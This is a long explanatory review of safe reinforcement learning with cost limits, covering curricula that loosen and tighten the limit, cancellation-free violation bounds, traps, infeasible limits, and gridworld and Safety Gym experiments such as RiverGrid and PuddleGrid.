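The agent starts at the top of a tree and turns left or right H times to reach one of 2^H leaves at the bottom. Every leaf gives a reward of 1. The leaves increase in cost from left to right, and only the leftmost meets the deployment limit. At first the agent turns at random.

Under the strict limit, a rollout earns a reward only if all H turns go left, which has probability (1/2)^H. The agent needs 2^H rollouts on average to earn its first reward, and its policy does not change until then.

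The curriculum breaks the problem into single turns. Take a tree with three levels and leaves that cost 0 to 7 from left to right. With a limit of 3, the four leaves on the left count as successes. Any rollout that starts with a left turn earns 1 and any other earns 0, so the agent soon learns its first turn. It learns the second turn when the limit is tightened to 1, and the third when the limit is tightened to 0. About half of the rollouts succeed at each stage, which makes the better action easy to identify.

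Tzannetos and colleagues give the number of rollouts that the curriculum needs as

N = Σ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²(1 − ε)^(t−1)), summed over levels t = 1 to H.

In this formula, ε is the largest probability of a wrong turn that may remain at each node along the left edge, and δ is the permitted chance that learning fails. The expression ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sample average is likely to stray from the true average. The factor (1 − ε)^(t−1) compensates for rollouts that take a wrong turn before they reach the level being learned. With ε = 2/(H + 1), the total grows roughly as H³. With δ = 0.05, the formula gives these figures:

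| Levels | Strict training | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | about 1,620 |
| 12 | 4,096 | about 2,750 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | about 12,400 |

The curriculum needs far fewer rollouts than strict training for deep trees but has no advantage for shallow ones. These figures overstate its advantage, partly because the proof allows a 5 percent chance of failure at every level. Dividing the 5 percent among the levels, so that it covers the whole run, raises the requirement to about 4,600 rollouts for 12 levels, slightly more than strict training needs, and to about 22,400 for 20 levels.

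The other problem, which is more serious for safety, is that the theorem guarantees little compliance. With 12 levels, ε is 2/13, so the agent may take a wrong turn 15 percent of the time at each of the 12 nodes. The guaranteed chance of reaching the compliant leaf is (11/13)^12, or about 13 percent, so a policy that satisfies the theorem could break the deployment limit in 87 percent of episodes. If the designer asks for 95 percent compliance instead, the same formula requires about 1.2 million rollouts for 12 levels, and the curriculum beats the strict figure only from 24 levels up. The comparison also favors the strict limit in one way, because its figure rests on the assumption that the agent learns the whole path perfectly from its first success. Even so, the curriculum's requirement grows as a power of H, while the strict limit's requirement doubles with every level.

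This proof depends on the order of the leaves. Because costs rise from left to right, the turn that helps under a loose limit is always the one needed under the strict limit. Tzannetos and colleagues write that any tree can be rearranged to have this property, but swapping the branches at each node can't always sort the leaves. Suppose turning left first leads to leaves that cost 0, 5, 6 and 7, and turning right first leads to leaves that cost 1, 2, 3 and 4. Under a limit of 3, one of the four left leaves succeeds and three of the four right leaves do, so the agent learns to turn right. It can then get its cost down to 1 but no further. The budget rule never imposes a limit that the agent nearly always fails, so the limit stays at 1. Training under the strict limit would find the compliant leaf, which costs 0, after eight random rollouts on average.

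Fixed schedules failed in the same way on the RiverGrid detour. With the adaptive rule, the designer can at least detect the failure, because the training limit never reached the deployment limit.

### How much cost a gradual schedule permits

On a physical machine, the designer also needs to know how much harm the loose phase could do. Shperberg and colleagues derived a bound for agents trained with CPO. It starts from CPO's guarantee for a single update, under which the new policy's expected cost is at most the current limit plus an error term E. If the limit at episode b is D(b), and the agent updates once per episode, then adding up the guarantees over B episodes gives

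total expected cost ≤ [D(1) + … + D(B)] + [E₁ + … + E_B].

A linear schedule falls in equal steps from the training limit d_t to the deployment limit d_d, so its average is halfway between them. The first bracket is therefore B(d_d + d_t)/2. With B = 1,000, d_t = 15 and d_d = 3, it is 9,000, compared with 3,000 if the agent trains under the strict limit throughout. Shperberg and colleagues note that other fixed schedules have similar bounds. For the same limits, the figure is about 8,000 for their exponential schedule and about 10,600 for their cosine schedule, which stays loose for longer.

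A designer can also use the formula to choose the starting limit. If the machine can tolerate a total cost of 6,000 over the 1,000 episodes, a linear schedule that ends at 3 should start at 9.

This calculation leaves out the second bracket, which can be much larger than the first. For the values used earlier to illustrate CPO's guarantee, the second bracket adds 140,000 over 1,000 episodes, more than the largest total cost possible in that example. The figure of 9,000 is therefore better treated as a planning estimate.

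The bound also guarantees little about the final policy at deployment, even though the last limit in the schedule is d_d. CPO's guarantee assumes that each update can find a policy close to the old one whose estimated cost is within the current limit. An agent stuck with a river crossing may have no such policy nearby, in which case CPO switches to its recovery step and the guarantee no longer applies.

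### When violations cancel out

Suppose the cost limit is 25 and an algorithm alternates between two policies, one with an expected cost of 45 and the other with an expected cost of 5. Over 1,000 episodes, the average expected cost is 25, so the algorithm appears to comply even though it used the unsafe policy in 500 of them.

An expected constraint already averages over the episodes that a single policy might produce. The average here runs over different policies, and half of them break even the expected constraint. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, called this cancellation of errors and distinguished two ways of adding up violations over K episodes:

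signed total = Σ (J_C(π_k) − d)

uncancelled total = Σ max(0, J_C(π_k) − d).

In the example, the signed total is 0 and the uncancelled total is 500 × 20 = 10,000.

Efroni and colleagues analysed four algorithms. Two of them plan each episode by linear programming, an exact method for optimizing under constraints. For these, they proved that the uncancelled total grows no faster than about √K, where K is the number of episodes. Quadrupling the number of episodes therefore roughly doubles the bound, and the average violation per episode shrinks towards zero. The other two algorithms adjust a penalty weight, as PPO-Lagrangian and most practical algorithms for large problems do. For these, they could bound only the signed total.

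Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, showed that the gap appears in practice as well as in the proofs. They ran a standard penalty-weight algorithm on small random problems in which reward conflicted with safety, and it alternated between meeting and violating the safety constraint throughout the run. Changing the learning rate made these swings faster or slower but no smaller. By the signed measure, this algorithm performed better than their safer proposed replacement.

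Their replacement damps the swings with two small changes. It gives the policy a bonus for staying random, and it shrinks the penalty weight slightly at every update, so that old violations gradually stop affecting the weight. They proved that its uncancelled total grows no faster than about K^0.93. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Müller, Ramponi and colleagues, 2023) described an earlier algorithm that achieved √K but required much more computation.

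| Algorithm | Bound on uncancelled total | Growth of the bound when training is ten times longer |
|---|---|---|
| Efroni and colleagues, linear programming | √K | 3.2 times |
| Efroni and colleagues, penalty weight | none proved | – |
| Müller and colleagues, 2023 | √K | 3.2 times |
| Müller and colleagues, 2024 | K^0.93 | 8.5 times |
| Zuo and colleagues | nearly constant | about 1 |

A bound of K^0.93 is weak, because making training ten times longer lowers the permitted violation per episode by only about 15 percent. The bound is still enough to prove that the share of seriously unsafe episodes approaches zero as training continues, which no bound on the signed total can prove.

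Zuo and colleagues obtained the strongest result in the table by tightening the limit instead of relaxing it. Their algorithm, FlexDOME, begins with a limit stricter than the real one and eases towards it. The extra margin absorbs the agent's early errors and shrinks no faster than those errors do. However, the algorithm learns more slowly. The total reward lost relative to the best safe policy can grow as K^(5/6), compared with √K for the best algorithms. The margin also halves only when the number of episodes grows 64-fold. In their own experiments, they multiplied the theoretical margin by 0.00001 because the full version was too cautious. A "nearly constant" total violation can still be large, since the proof allows the worst possible violation throughout an initial period whose length depends on the problem.

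A cost-limit curriculum fails this test by design. The linear schedule from 15 to 3 permits an uncancelled total of about 6,000 over 1,000 episodes and 24,000 over 4,000, so the average permitted violation stays at about 6 per episode however long training runs. A schedule that loosened the limit by 12/√b at episode b would permit totals of about 740 and 1,500 over the same numbers of episodes. Combining a loose start with a bound that improves with longer training therefore requires tightening early, which leaves less time for the exploration that relaxation is supposed to provide.

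High reward during the loose phase can also be misleading. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) bounds this effect for the simpler problem of choosing a controller in each round. A policy can earn more than the best compliant policy only in rounds where it exceeds the limit, and then by at most λ* per unit of excess, where λ* is the penalty weight at the best compliant solution. If λ* is 2, a policy that exceeds the limit by 10 can earn up to 20 more than the best compliant policy. The designer can expect to lose that extra reward when the limit tightens.

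### The price of exact compliance

Permanently allowing costs slightly above the limit makes learning much easier. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, compared two goals for the policy an agent returns at the end of training. Both require a reward within ε of the best possible. The first allows the policy's expected cost to exceed the limit by up to ε, while the second does not allow it to exceed the limit at all.

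With the tolerance, the algorithm needs on the order of SAH³/ε² episodes, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of steps per episode. This matches the known minimum for learning with no safety constraint. Exact compliance requires about H²/ζ² times as many episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. Here ζ, the Slater constant, is the gap between the limit and the lowest cost any policy can achieve. For a task of 20 steps, the factor is 100 with a gap of 2 and 1,600 with a gap of 0.5.

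The dependence on ζ comes from the problem as well as the algorithm. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (2022) proves, for a closely related setting, that no algorithm can avoid it. When few policies are safe, the agent needs very precise estimates to be sure that it has found one.

When small violations are tolerated, the algorithm of Liu and colleagues plans with a limit slightly above the true one. When compliance must be exact, it plans with a limit slightly below the true one to compensate for its deliberately optimistic cost estimates. A curriculum that stops tightening exactly at the deployment limit leaves no such margin.

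### Why zero violations in training require prior knowledge

Even exact compliance in this sense applies only to the final policy. The agent may still break the limit while it learns, and without prior knowledge this risk is unavoidable. For example, if an agent faces two buttons, one harmless and one harmful, and has nothing to tell them apart, whichever it presses first could be the harmful one. Müller and colleagues point out that the agent cannot know an action is unsafe without trying it at least once, unless the designer makes further assumptions.

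One possible assumption is that somebody already understands the hazards. *AlwaysSafe* (Simão, Jansen and Spaan, 2021) gives the agent a compact model of the parts of the environment that affect safety. A delivery robot's designer, for example, might know exactly how the robot moves near a staircase without knowing which routes are fastest. From the compact model, the algorithm computes a cautious policy that is certain to be safe but may earn little reward. It also uses the agent's experience to compute a policy that aims for more reward, and checks whether that policy would be safe in every environment consistent with the data. If not, the algorithm tightens the cost limit and tries again. If no limit produces a policy that passes, the agent uses the cautious policy and collects more data.

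Simão and colleagues tested this on a cliff-walking task. AlwaysSafe never broke the constraint during training and eventually reached optimal performance, whereas one of Efroni and colleagues' linear-programming algorithms broke it in early episodes. The guarantee depends on the compact model being right, and an error in it could make the cautious policy unsafe from the first episode.

Another option is to start from a policy known to be safe. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, obtain one from old data or a simulator and use it as a fallback. At each step, their algorithm, SOOPER, adds the cost so far to a pessimistic forecast of the remaining cost if the fallback took over after the next action. Suppose the limit is 25 and the agent has incurred 10. A forecast of 12 brings the total to 22, so the agent may go ahead, but a forecast of 16 brings it to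 26, so the fallback takes over.

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, this procedure keeps expected cost within the limit in every training episode. Besides the safe fallback, the proof requires that the environment change smoothly, with known bounds on how sharply, and that the agent's model of the environment include reliable estimates of its own uncertainty. The agent still gets some of the freedom that relaxation offers, because it can try potentially unsafe behaviour inside its learned model, where mistakes do no harm, while the real machine stays under the strict limit.

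### Traps

Traps, or mistakes that can't be undone, weaken guarantees that count violations over many episodes. In the analysis by Efroni and colleagues, every episode begins in the same state, as in a benchmark that resets after a fatal error. A total of order √K over K episodes is then a sensible measure of harm. But a robot destroyed by a fall can't start another episode after that first violation.

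Without resets, it may be impossible to guarantee even that an agent will eventually learn a good policy. Suppose that one of two identical doors leads to the task and the other locks behind the agent forever. An agent that picks the wrong door earns nothing from then on, so no algorithm can guarantee good long-run performance without some prior information about the doors. Some proofs therefore assume that the environment is ergodic, which roughly means that the agent can always return to states it has visited. Efroni and colleagues note that a method by Zheng and Ratliff, which keeps the agent within its limits throughout learning, needs this assumption as well as a safe initial policy and full knowledge of how actions change the state. According to Wendl and colleagues, other methods have relied on resetting the system by hand at every time step, or on an emergency stop that works in any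 state.

A trap can also begin well before any cost appears. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) illustrates this with a braking vehicle that repeatedly passes a one-step safety check until a violation is unavoidable. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second and can slow down by 5 metres per second every second, so it needs 40 metres to stop. At 30 metres from a wall, no action can prevent a crash, but the next step is still free of collisions and a cost that counts only collisions is still zero.

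In a simulator, an agent that is allowed to crash a few times learns when it is too late to brake. On a real road, the designer would have to mark the states from which a crash is inevitable as hazardous too, which again requires knowing which states those are.

### Limits that no policy can meet

Nearly all of these proofs assume that some policy satisfies the constraint, usually with some margin. A designer who doesn't know the environment well may set a limit that no policy can meet. Suppose the limit is 5 and the lowest cost any policy can achieve is 8. PPO-Lagrangian then measures an excess of at least 3 after every batch. With a learning rate of 0.02, the penalty weight rises by at least 0.06 per update and never falls, so the reward eventually has almost no influence on the policy. *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning*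 (2026), which concerns agents that learn by copying demonstrations, quotes an earlier report of a similar problem, in which constraints that stayed unsatisfied for a long time made learning unstable.

A cost-limit curriculum only postpones this problem, because it ends at the same impossible limit. The adaptive rule of Tzannetos and colleagues would stop tightening at the lowest limit that the agent can meet about half the time. That prevents the collapse in learning, but the agent still doesn't meet the final limit.

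Resilient constrained reinforcement learning, which Ding and colleagues proposed in 2023, makes the relaxation permanent and puts a price on it. The algorithm chooses a policy and an amount of relaxation ξ together:

maximize J(π) − h(ξ) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d + ξ,

where h(ξ) is a price that rises ever more steeply as the limit loosens. With h(ξ) = ξ²/2, for instance, the first small loosening is almost free, while at ξ = 3 each further unit costs about 3 units of reward. The algorithm loosens the limit until the extra reward no longer covers the extra price. In the impossible example, it has to choose a ξ of at least 3, because no policy costs less than 8. It may choose more if a riskier policy earns enough.

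The same mechanism can loosen a limit that the agent could have met. If each extra unit of cost adds 2 units of reward, the best choice under this penalty is ξ = 2, and the deployed agent exceeds the original limit. That may be acceptable when the limit was a rough guess at tolerable wear on a machine. When the limit comes from a law or from the strength of a bridge, the designer has to change the task or the equipment rather than the limit.

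## Gridworld experiments on loosening the limit

The cost-limit curriculum of Shperberg and colleagues helped on one of the two RiverGrid maps and hurt on the other. The maps have so few routes that it is possible to work out the probable reason.

### Three fixed schedules

The method, called CLiC for Cost-Limit Curriculum, adds a "teacher" to an existing algorithm such as CPO or PPO-Lagrangian. The teacher is a short program that sets the cost limit before each episode. In its simplest form it follows a fixed schedule:

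limit = d_d + (d_t − d_d) × w(p).

Here d_t and d_d are again the training and deployment limits, and p is the fraction of training completed. The weight w falls from 1 to 0 along one of three curves. For a limit that falls from 15 to 3, they give these values:

| Schedule | w(p) | p = 0.25 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.75 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 − p | 12.0 | 9.0 | 6.0 | 4.2 |
| Cosine | cos(πp/2) | 14.1 | 11.5 | 7.6 | 4.9 |
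| Exponential | (e^(−p) − e^(−1)) / (1 − e^(−1)) | 10.8 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |

The cosine schedule keeps the limit loose the longest and then tightens it the fastest, by 1.9 in the last tenth of training, compared with 1.2 for the linear schedule and 0.7 for the exponential one. The exponential schedule decays fairly slowly. A decay five times as fast would have brought the limit down to 3.9 by the halfway point.

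All three schedules reach the deployment limit only in the last training episode, so the agent gets almost no practice under the limit it will face. *Safety Modulation* (2025) uses a schedule that leaves time for this practice. Its limit starts at η times the deployment limit, falls linearly to the deployment limit over a set number of training rounds, and then stays there. With η = 5 and a deployment limit of 3, the limit again falls from 15 to 3, but the designer can have it reach 3 halfway through training. The paper gives a second reason for starting with a loose limit. Early in training, the network that predicts future costs is inaccurate, and under a strict limit its errors could lead the algorithm to penalize the agent too heavily.

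None of the three CLiC formulas works with an infinite training limit, which is what a simulator would allow. Shperberg and colleagues suggest running the agent for a few episodes first and using the costs it incurs as the starting limit.

### A crossing that strict training misses

RiverGrid is based on MiniGrid. The agent has to reach a green goal tile, and the cost is the number of time steps it spends on river tiles.

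On the crossing map, the agent must cross at least five river tiles to reach the goal, and the limit is five, so walking straight ahead solves the task but uses the entire limit. When trained under this limit from the start, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian both learned to stay at the starting position. Each algorithm learned to cross when Shperberg and colleagues combined it with any of the three fixed schedules.

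Strict training probably fails here because the limit leaves no room for the mistakes an agent makes while learning. Suppose the agent chooses at random between moving forward, turning left and turning right, and has just entered the river facing the goal. It must move forward five times in a row to stay within the limit, because a turn also uses a time step in the water. The chance of this is (1/3)⁵, or 1 in 243. Even an agent that wastes only one river step in ten needs about 5.6 steps on average to cross, so it exceeds the limit unless it stays on the bank in some episodes.

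These algorithms improve a policy by trying varied actions and comparing the results. On the crossing map, an agent that always attempts the crossing can't meet the strict limit until it stops varying its actions in the water. A limit of 15 would allow ten wasted steps, enough for an unskilled agent to get across and earn the reward. As the agent learns to walk straight, its cost falls towards five even without a tighter limit, so tightening the limit removes only steps it no longer needs.

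*Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) describes a more general version of this problem. Penalties early in training discourage exploration, so the agent learns from a narrow range of states and becomes too cautious. Researchers have proposed resetting an agent that relies too heavily on its early experience. In the paper's test, however, resetting an agent to make it less cautious led to significantly more failures during training. Loosening the limit has a similar drawback, since the agent has to spend more time in the river to learn how to cross it.

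### A detour that loose training misses

On the detour map, the limit is one river tile, and the agent can reach the goal by walking around the water. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian both found this route when they trained under the deployment limit throughout. With each of the three fixed schedules, both algorithms ended with a policy that broke the limit.

Shperberg and colleagues do not give the starting limit or the number of river tiles on the wet route. Suppose that the limit falls from 15 to 1 and the wet route crosses three tiles. At first the wet route is well within the limit. If it is also shorter, it earns more reward because of discounting or a penalty for each step, so the agent learns to take it.

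Only a limit below three discourages this habit. The limit is below three for the last 14 percent of training with the linear schedule, the last 22 percent with the exponential schedule, and the last 9 percent with the cosine schedule. Before then, the wet route is the best policy available, and nothing causes PPO-Lagrangian's penalty weight to rise.

By the time the limit drops below three, the agent has almost stopped trying anything else. If it turns aside at the riverbank in 1 percent of episodes, it must still make nine correct moves in a row on tiles it has rarely visited to complete the detour. With a one-in-three chance of getting each move right, it would complete the detour about once in two million episodes.

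Next, the algorithm searches for a small policy change that will reduce the cost. It evaluates the options using recent episodes, which include crossings and perhaps a few cases where the agent stayed on the bank. The behaviour with the lowest cost in these episodes is staying out of the water, which earns nothing, and none of them indicates that the bank leads to the goal. An agent that has only half learned the detour sometimes leaves the crossing and gets lost, so it earns less than one that keeps crossing. A series of small improvements is therefore unlikely to get past that stage, and training ends with the agent still crossing the river.

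An agent trained under the strict limit doesn't have this habit to unlearn. The cost signal pushes it away from the river while its actions are still close to random, so it explores dry ground, where the detour is.

Shperberg and colleagues say that trust-region methods, such as CPO, are particularly prone to this failure, although PPO-Lagrangian failed as well. A simpler possible explanation is that the agents ran out of time, because the schedules reach the deployment limit only at the end of training, whereas the strictly trained agents had all of training to adapt to it. Holding the limit at one long after the schedule ended would show whether the agents were stuck or just needed more training.

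An agent trained under a loose limit that is later tightened does worse than a strictly trained agent on the detour map but better on the crossing map, so neither method is always better. The two results suggest that the outcome depends on how closely the safe policy resembles the risky one.

The one success and one failure don't show how often relaxation works in practice, because Shperberg and colleagues designed each map to illustrate its effect. To estimate how often it works, researchers would have to test relaxation on many maps with different river widths and detour lengths. The RiverGrid results also don't include the number of runs or a success rate, which matter because an algorithm that relies on random exploration can find a route in one run and miss it in the next.

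### A teacher that waits

Shperberg and colleagues give three criticisms of their own fixed schedules. A schedule may keep changing the limit before the agent has learned a stable policy, may end with an agent that breaks the deployment limit, and may waste episodes on limits so far above the agent's actual cost that tightening them has no effect.

Their adaptive teacher starts at the training limit and looks at two consecutive windows of W episodes each. If average reward and cost have changed by no more than a set fraction from one window to the next, it treats the agent as having converged. The fraction was 10 percent in their later experiments with simulated robots. The teacher then does one of three things:

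- If the agent has not converged, the limit stays the same.
- If the agent has converged and complies with the current limit, the teacher tightens the limit.
- If the agent has converged but exceeds the limit, the teacher adds random noise to the policy so that the agent tries other actions.

The rule for tightening is

new limit = max(d_d, C − (C − d_d)/(B − b)),

where C is the agent's recent average cost and B − b is the number of training episodes left. Suppose the current limit is 15, the deployment limit is 3, the agent's average cost is 11 and 400 episodes remain. The new limit is 11 − 8/400 = 10.98. The teacher skips the range between 15 and 11, which the agent wasn't using. In the 2023 version, Shperberg and colleagues lowered the limit from its current value instead, so the teacher could spend many episodes working through unused allowance.

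Taken literally, the newer formula tightens the limit very slowly below the agent's actual cost. The teacher changes the limit at most once per window, so windows of 20 episodes allow about 20 changes. If the agent's cost only just matched each new limit, those changes would close about a sixth of the gap between 11 and 3. The limit can reach its deployment value in time only if the agent reduces its cost by more than each new limit requires.

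Suppose the agent has settled on crossing three river tiles. The teacher sets the limit slightly below three, and when the agent keeps crossing, the teacher adds noise. The noise makes the agent stray along the bank more often, and it may eventually find the detour, a route to the goal that avoids the water. Once it has learned this route, its cost is zero and the teacher can move the limit straight to one. On the detour map, both CPO and PPO-Lagrangian learned the best compliant policy with this teacher.

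The adaptive teacher differs from a fixed schedule in both the timing of the limits and the added noise. Shperberg and colleagues did not test these changes separately on RiverGrid, so it is unclear which one made the difference. Random steps near a river are harmless in a simulator, but on a physical robot they could cause the accidents that the limit is supposed to prevent.

### Lava with no allowance at deployment

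Tzannetos and colleagues tested their adaptive rule on PuddleGrid, a MiniGrid variant. The rule sets the strictest limit at which about half of recent episodes succeed. The agent observes its position and direction, and can move forward, turn left or turn right. Each time step on lava counts as 1 toward the limit, and an episode lasts at most 200 steps. At deployment the limit is 0, so the agent earns its reward of 1 only by reaching the goal without touching lava.

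One version of PuddleGrid has a single task. Another has 100 tasks, with the start and the goal on opposite sides of the lava, and the agent also observes where the goal is. The policy was a small neural network trained with REINFORCE, a basic algorithm that makes the actions from rewarded episodes more likely. Tzannetos and colleagues ran each method ten times and evaluated every agent under the limit of 0. The main alternatives differed in the cost budget that the agent had during training:

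| Method | Budget during training |
|---|---|
| Adaptive | As strict as the agent's recent success rate allows |
| Strict | 0 throughout |
| Unconstrained | No limit |
| Random | A new random budget in each episode |
| Exponential decay | A fixed curve from loose to strict |

The adaptive rule gave the best results on both versions, although the paper shows the scores only as curves. Exponential decay also trained agents effectively on these tasks, where the deployment limit is fixed. ProCuRL-Target, an earlier curriculum method from the same group, did relatively well too, but it requires the agent to observe its budget. The results were similar when Tzannetos and colleagues replaced REINFORCE with PPO.

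The random budget works poorly in training because it gives the agent little reason to look for a route that avoids lava. If the budgets were whole numbers drawn evenly from 0 to 200, a route with four steps on lava would still earn its reward in 98 percent of episodes. With no limit, the agent would have no reason to look for a lava-free route.

The adaptive rule has one main setting, the target success rate β. Besides the usual 0.5, Tzannetos and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 0.9. The rule becomes strict training at β = 0 and unconstrained training at β = 1, so these tests covered most of the range. Performance on the single-task PuddleGrid remained good across the values tested. Higher values slowed the tightening, because the agent had to succeed more often before its budget could fall.

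The fixed exponential schedule was much more sensitive to its own main setting, the number of episodes over which the budget decays. Tzannetos and colleagues tried 5,000 episodes, 50,000 episodes, half of the training run and the whole run. Some schedules were competitive in some environments, but none did well in all of them. Decay over half of the run was the most stable choice, though it still scored below the adaptive rule. A designer would not normally know how long the decay should last, but the researchers helped the fixed schedule by estimating this from how quickly the adaptive rule had converged.

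The score combines safety with task success. An agent that walks through lava to the goal gets 0, and so does one that stands still until time runs out. If an agent succeeds in 90 percent of episodes, the other 10 percent might all be harmless timeouts or all involve lava. The curves for β show the budget the agent was allowed during training, not the number of steps it spent on lava. PuddleGrid therefore provides good evidence about how often an agent succeeds safely, but less about how much harm it does when it fails.

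### Strict limits do not all work the same way

PuddleGrid resembles the detour map in that an agent can always avoid the lava. Yet strict training found the safe route on the detour map but fell behind the adaptive rule in PuddleGrid.

The most likely reason is how each experiment enforces its limit. In RiverGrid, every step in the water produces a cost, so the algorithm can learn to avoid the river even in episodes that never reach the goal. Under the strict limit in PuddleGrid, the agent gets 0 both for touching lava and for wandering on safe ground until the episode ends, so the reward does not distinguish lava from safe ground. The agent learns nothing useful until it happens to complete a lava-free route. The comparison includes no algorithm that learns from a separate cost signal, such as PPO-Lagrangian, so it may exaggerate how much relaxation would help one.

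The layout of the hazard may also matter. An agent can learn to avoid a puddle of lava gradually, through routes that touch four lava tiles, then three, then two, each a small change from the one before. A budget that tightens slowly would reward each improvement. If the agent can only cross a river of lava or take a long detour around it, it has no intermediate routes to learn from.

Strict enforcement can even speed up learning if it blocks dangerous moves instead of punishing them. Pranger and Könighofer trained agents to cross a slippery area beside lava, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 1 for slipping into the lava. In results averaged over five runs, agents trained with a shield that blocked dangerous moves earned high rewards early and had few accidents. Agents without the shield eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept slipping into the lava throughout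 training.

The shield kept agents out of the lava but let them explore everywhere else, so they didn't have to choose between exploring and staying safe. This requires knowing in advance which moves are dangerous, which the researchers could calculate because they had an exact model of the environment. When the designer lacks such a model, the agent has to learn about hazards from experience, and the case for a loose limit is stronger.

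### Using what loose training teaches without deploying its policy

The detour map shows the danger of training a policy under loose constraints and then gradually tightening them. Two other gridworld studies avoid this danger by using the results of unrestricted training differently.

In *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*, Ni and Kamgarpour (2026) let the agent exceed the cost limit while it trains on many simulated tasks. On a new task, every policy it runs must keep the expected cost within the limit. Training produces a set of high-reward policies, each suited to a different simulated task, and one cautious policy that is safe in all of them.

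On the new task, the agent starts with the cautious policy and tries a more rewarding candidate in a small share of episodes. If the limit is 5, the cautious policy has a cost of 1 and the candidate could have a cost as high as 41, the agent can run the candidate in one in ten episodes, because 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 41 = 5. If the measured reward and cost match the predictions from training, the agent uses the candidate more often. If they don't, it discards the candidate and tries another.

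Ni and Kamgarpour prove that, with high probability, every policy the agent runs on the new task satisfies the constraint. In a 7-by-7 gridworld where the agent did not know in advance which task it would face, their method learned more efficiently than three others that also keep to the constraint while learning. Because the constraint applies to the average over episodes, a single episode with the candidate in the example above could still reach eight times the limit.

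The proof assumes that the new task resembles the training tasks, and that a single policy is safe in all of them by some margin. It also assumes that training has already found, for each simulated task, a nearly optimal policy that exceeds the limit by at most a small tolerance. The fixed CLiC schedules failed to produce such a policy on the detour map, so the method needs a training algorithm that doesn't get stuck in the same way.

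In *A Safe Exploration Strategy for Model-free Task Adaptation in Safety-constrained Grid Environments*, Entezami, Sahebdel and Gupta (2024) transfer a warning system from the practice phase instead of a policy. Their agent practiced for 4,000 episodes in a 10-by-10 MiniGrid environment with a moving obstacle. Collisions were harmless, and 60 percent of the agent's exploration was random. The researchers collected the states that had led to a collision within two time steps and trained a classifier to recognize similar ones.

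The agent then had to learn new tasks in three 15-by-15 grids, again with a moving obstacle. Whenever the classifier detected danger, a hand-written rule took over and either moved the agent out of the obstacle's path or kept it still until the obstacle had passed. Entezami and colleagues tested two standard learning algorithms, Q-learning and SARSA, with 20 runs of 2,000 episodes on each task.

| Algorithm and task | Collision rate, ordinary exploration | Collision rate, with classifier and rule |
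|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, task 1 | 28.7% | 6.2% |
| Q-learning, task 2 | 14.8% | 3.2% |
| Q-learning, task 3 | 12.9% | 4.8% |
| SARSA, task 1 | 17.0% | 1.1% |
| SARSA, task 2 | 10.1% | 0.9% |
| SARSA, task 3 | 9.2% | 2.7% |

Collisions fell by between 63 and 94 percent, and the agents also reached the goal more often. For Q-learning on the first task, the success rate rose from 67.9 to 86.0 percent. These figures come from training in the new grids, so they measure harm while the agents learn a new task. The rule remained active throughout, and the experiment did not test how the agents would behave without it.

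The comparison also doesn't isolate the value of the harmless practice, because the ordinary agents had neither the classifier nor the evasive rule. A hand-written warning based on distance from the obstacle might have prevented many of the same collisions. Practice would be more valuable when the designer can't describe the danger in advance, but the designer would still need a safe response to it. Entezami and colleagues acknowledge that such a response may be hard to define outside a grid, where stopping or stepping aside may not be enough.

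## Continuous-control experiments on moving the limit

A gridworld agent either steps on a river tile or stays off it, so a small cut in the cost limit can force it to take a completely different route. A simulated car can make smaller adjustments, such as swinging a little wider around a hazard so that it touches it for eight steps instead of ten. Tightening the limit gradually should therefore work better in continuous control, and most of the experiments support this. But researchers have also had good results from raising the limit during training, and from keeping it fixed and changing the task.

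### Lowering the limit in Safety Gym

Shperberg and colleagues tested CLiC, their cost-limit curriculum, on Safety Gym's car robot. The car had to reach a goal, press the right button or push a box, and each task was set to the version with the most hazards. Each agent ran for 10 million steps. The limit fell over the first 95 percent of the steps, and the last 500,000 steps, or 500 episodes, were the deployment phase. The researchers ran each combination of task, algorithm and schedule five times. For comparison, they trained CPO and PPO-Lagrangian under the deployment limit throughout.

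All four schedules increased return on all three tasks:

| Schedule | Gain over PPO-Lagrangian | Gain over CPO | Extra cost during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 10–300% | 3–30% | Lowest |
| Linear | 20–600% | 5–60% | Second lowest of the fixed schedules |
| Cosine | 20–400% | 10–40% | Highest of the fixed schedules |
| Adaptive | 40–900% | 15–80% | About the same as linear |

The fixed schedules ranked by training cost in the order their formulas suggest, but looser schedules didn't reliably earn more reward. The linear schedule earned more reward than the cosine schedule on two of the three tasks while incurring less cost, and the adaptive teacher earned more than both on every task. As on RiverGrid, the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the teacher's timing from the effect of the noise it adds.

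The largest percentage gains probably reflect the baseline's low return more than the curriculum's effect. A gain of 900 percent means ten times the return, which is easy to achieve if the baseline return is near zero. PPO-Lagrangian is known to be cautious in Safety Gym, so a strictly trained agent may have done little more than avoid hazards. The smaller gains over CPO, which takes more risks, fit this explanation.

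Agents trained with PPO-Lagrangian met the deployment limit with or without a curriculum, while those trained with CPO exceeded it either way. A schedule only changes the limit given to the algorithm, so it can't be expected to correct an algorithm that fails to meet that limit. The CPO agents earned more return at similar cost, but a designer who needed the limit to hold could not deploy them.

Shperberg and colleagues do not say whether the agents kept learning during the deployment phase. If they did, PPO-Lagrangian had another 500 episodes to correct any violations. If the policies were frozen, the result is stronger. Either way, the deployment phase used the same kind of environment as training.

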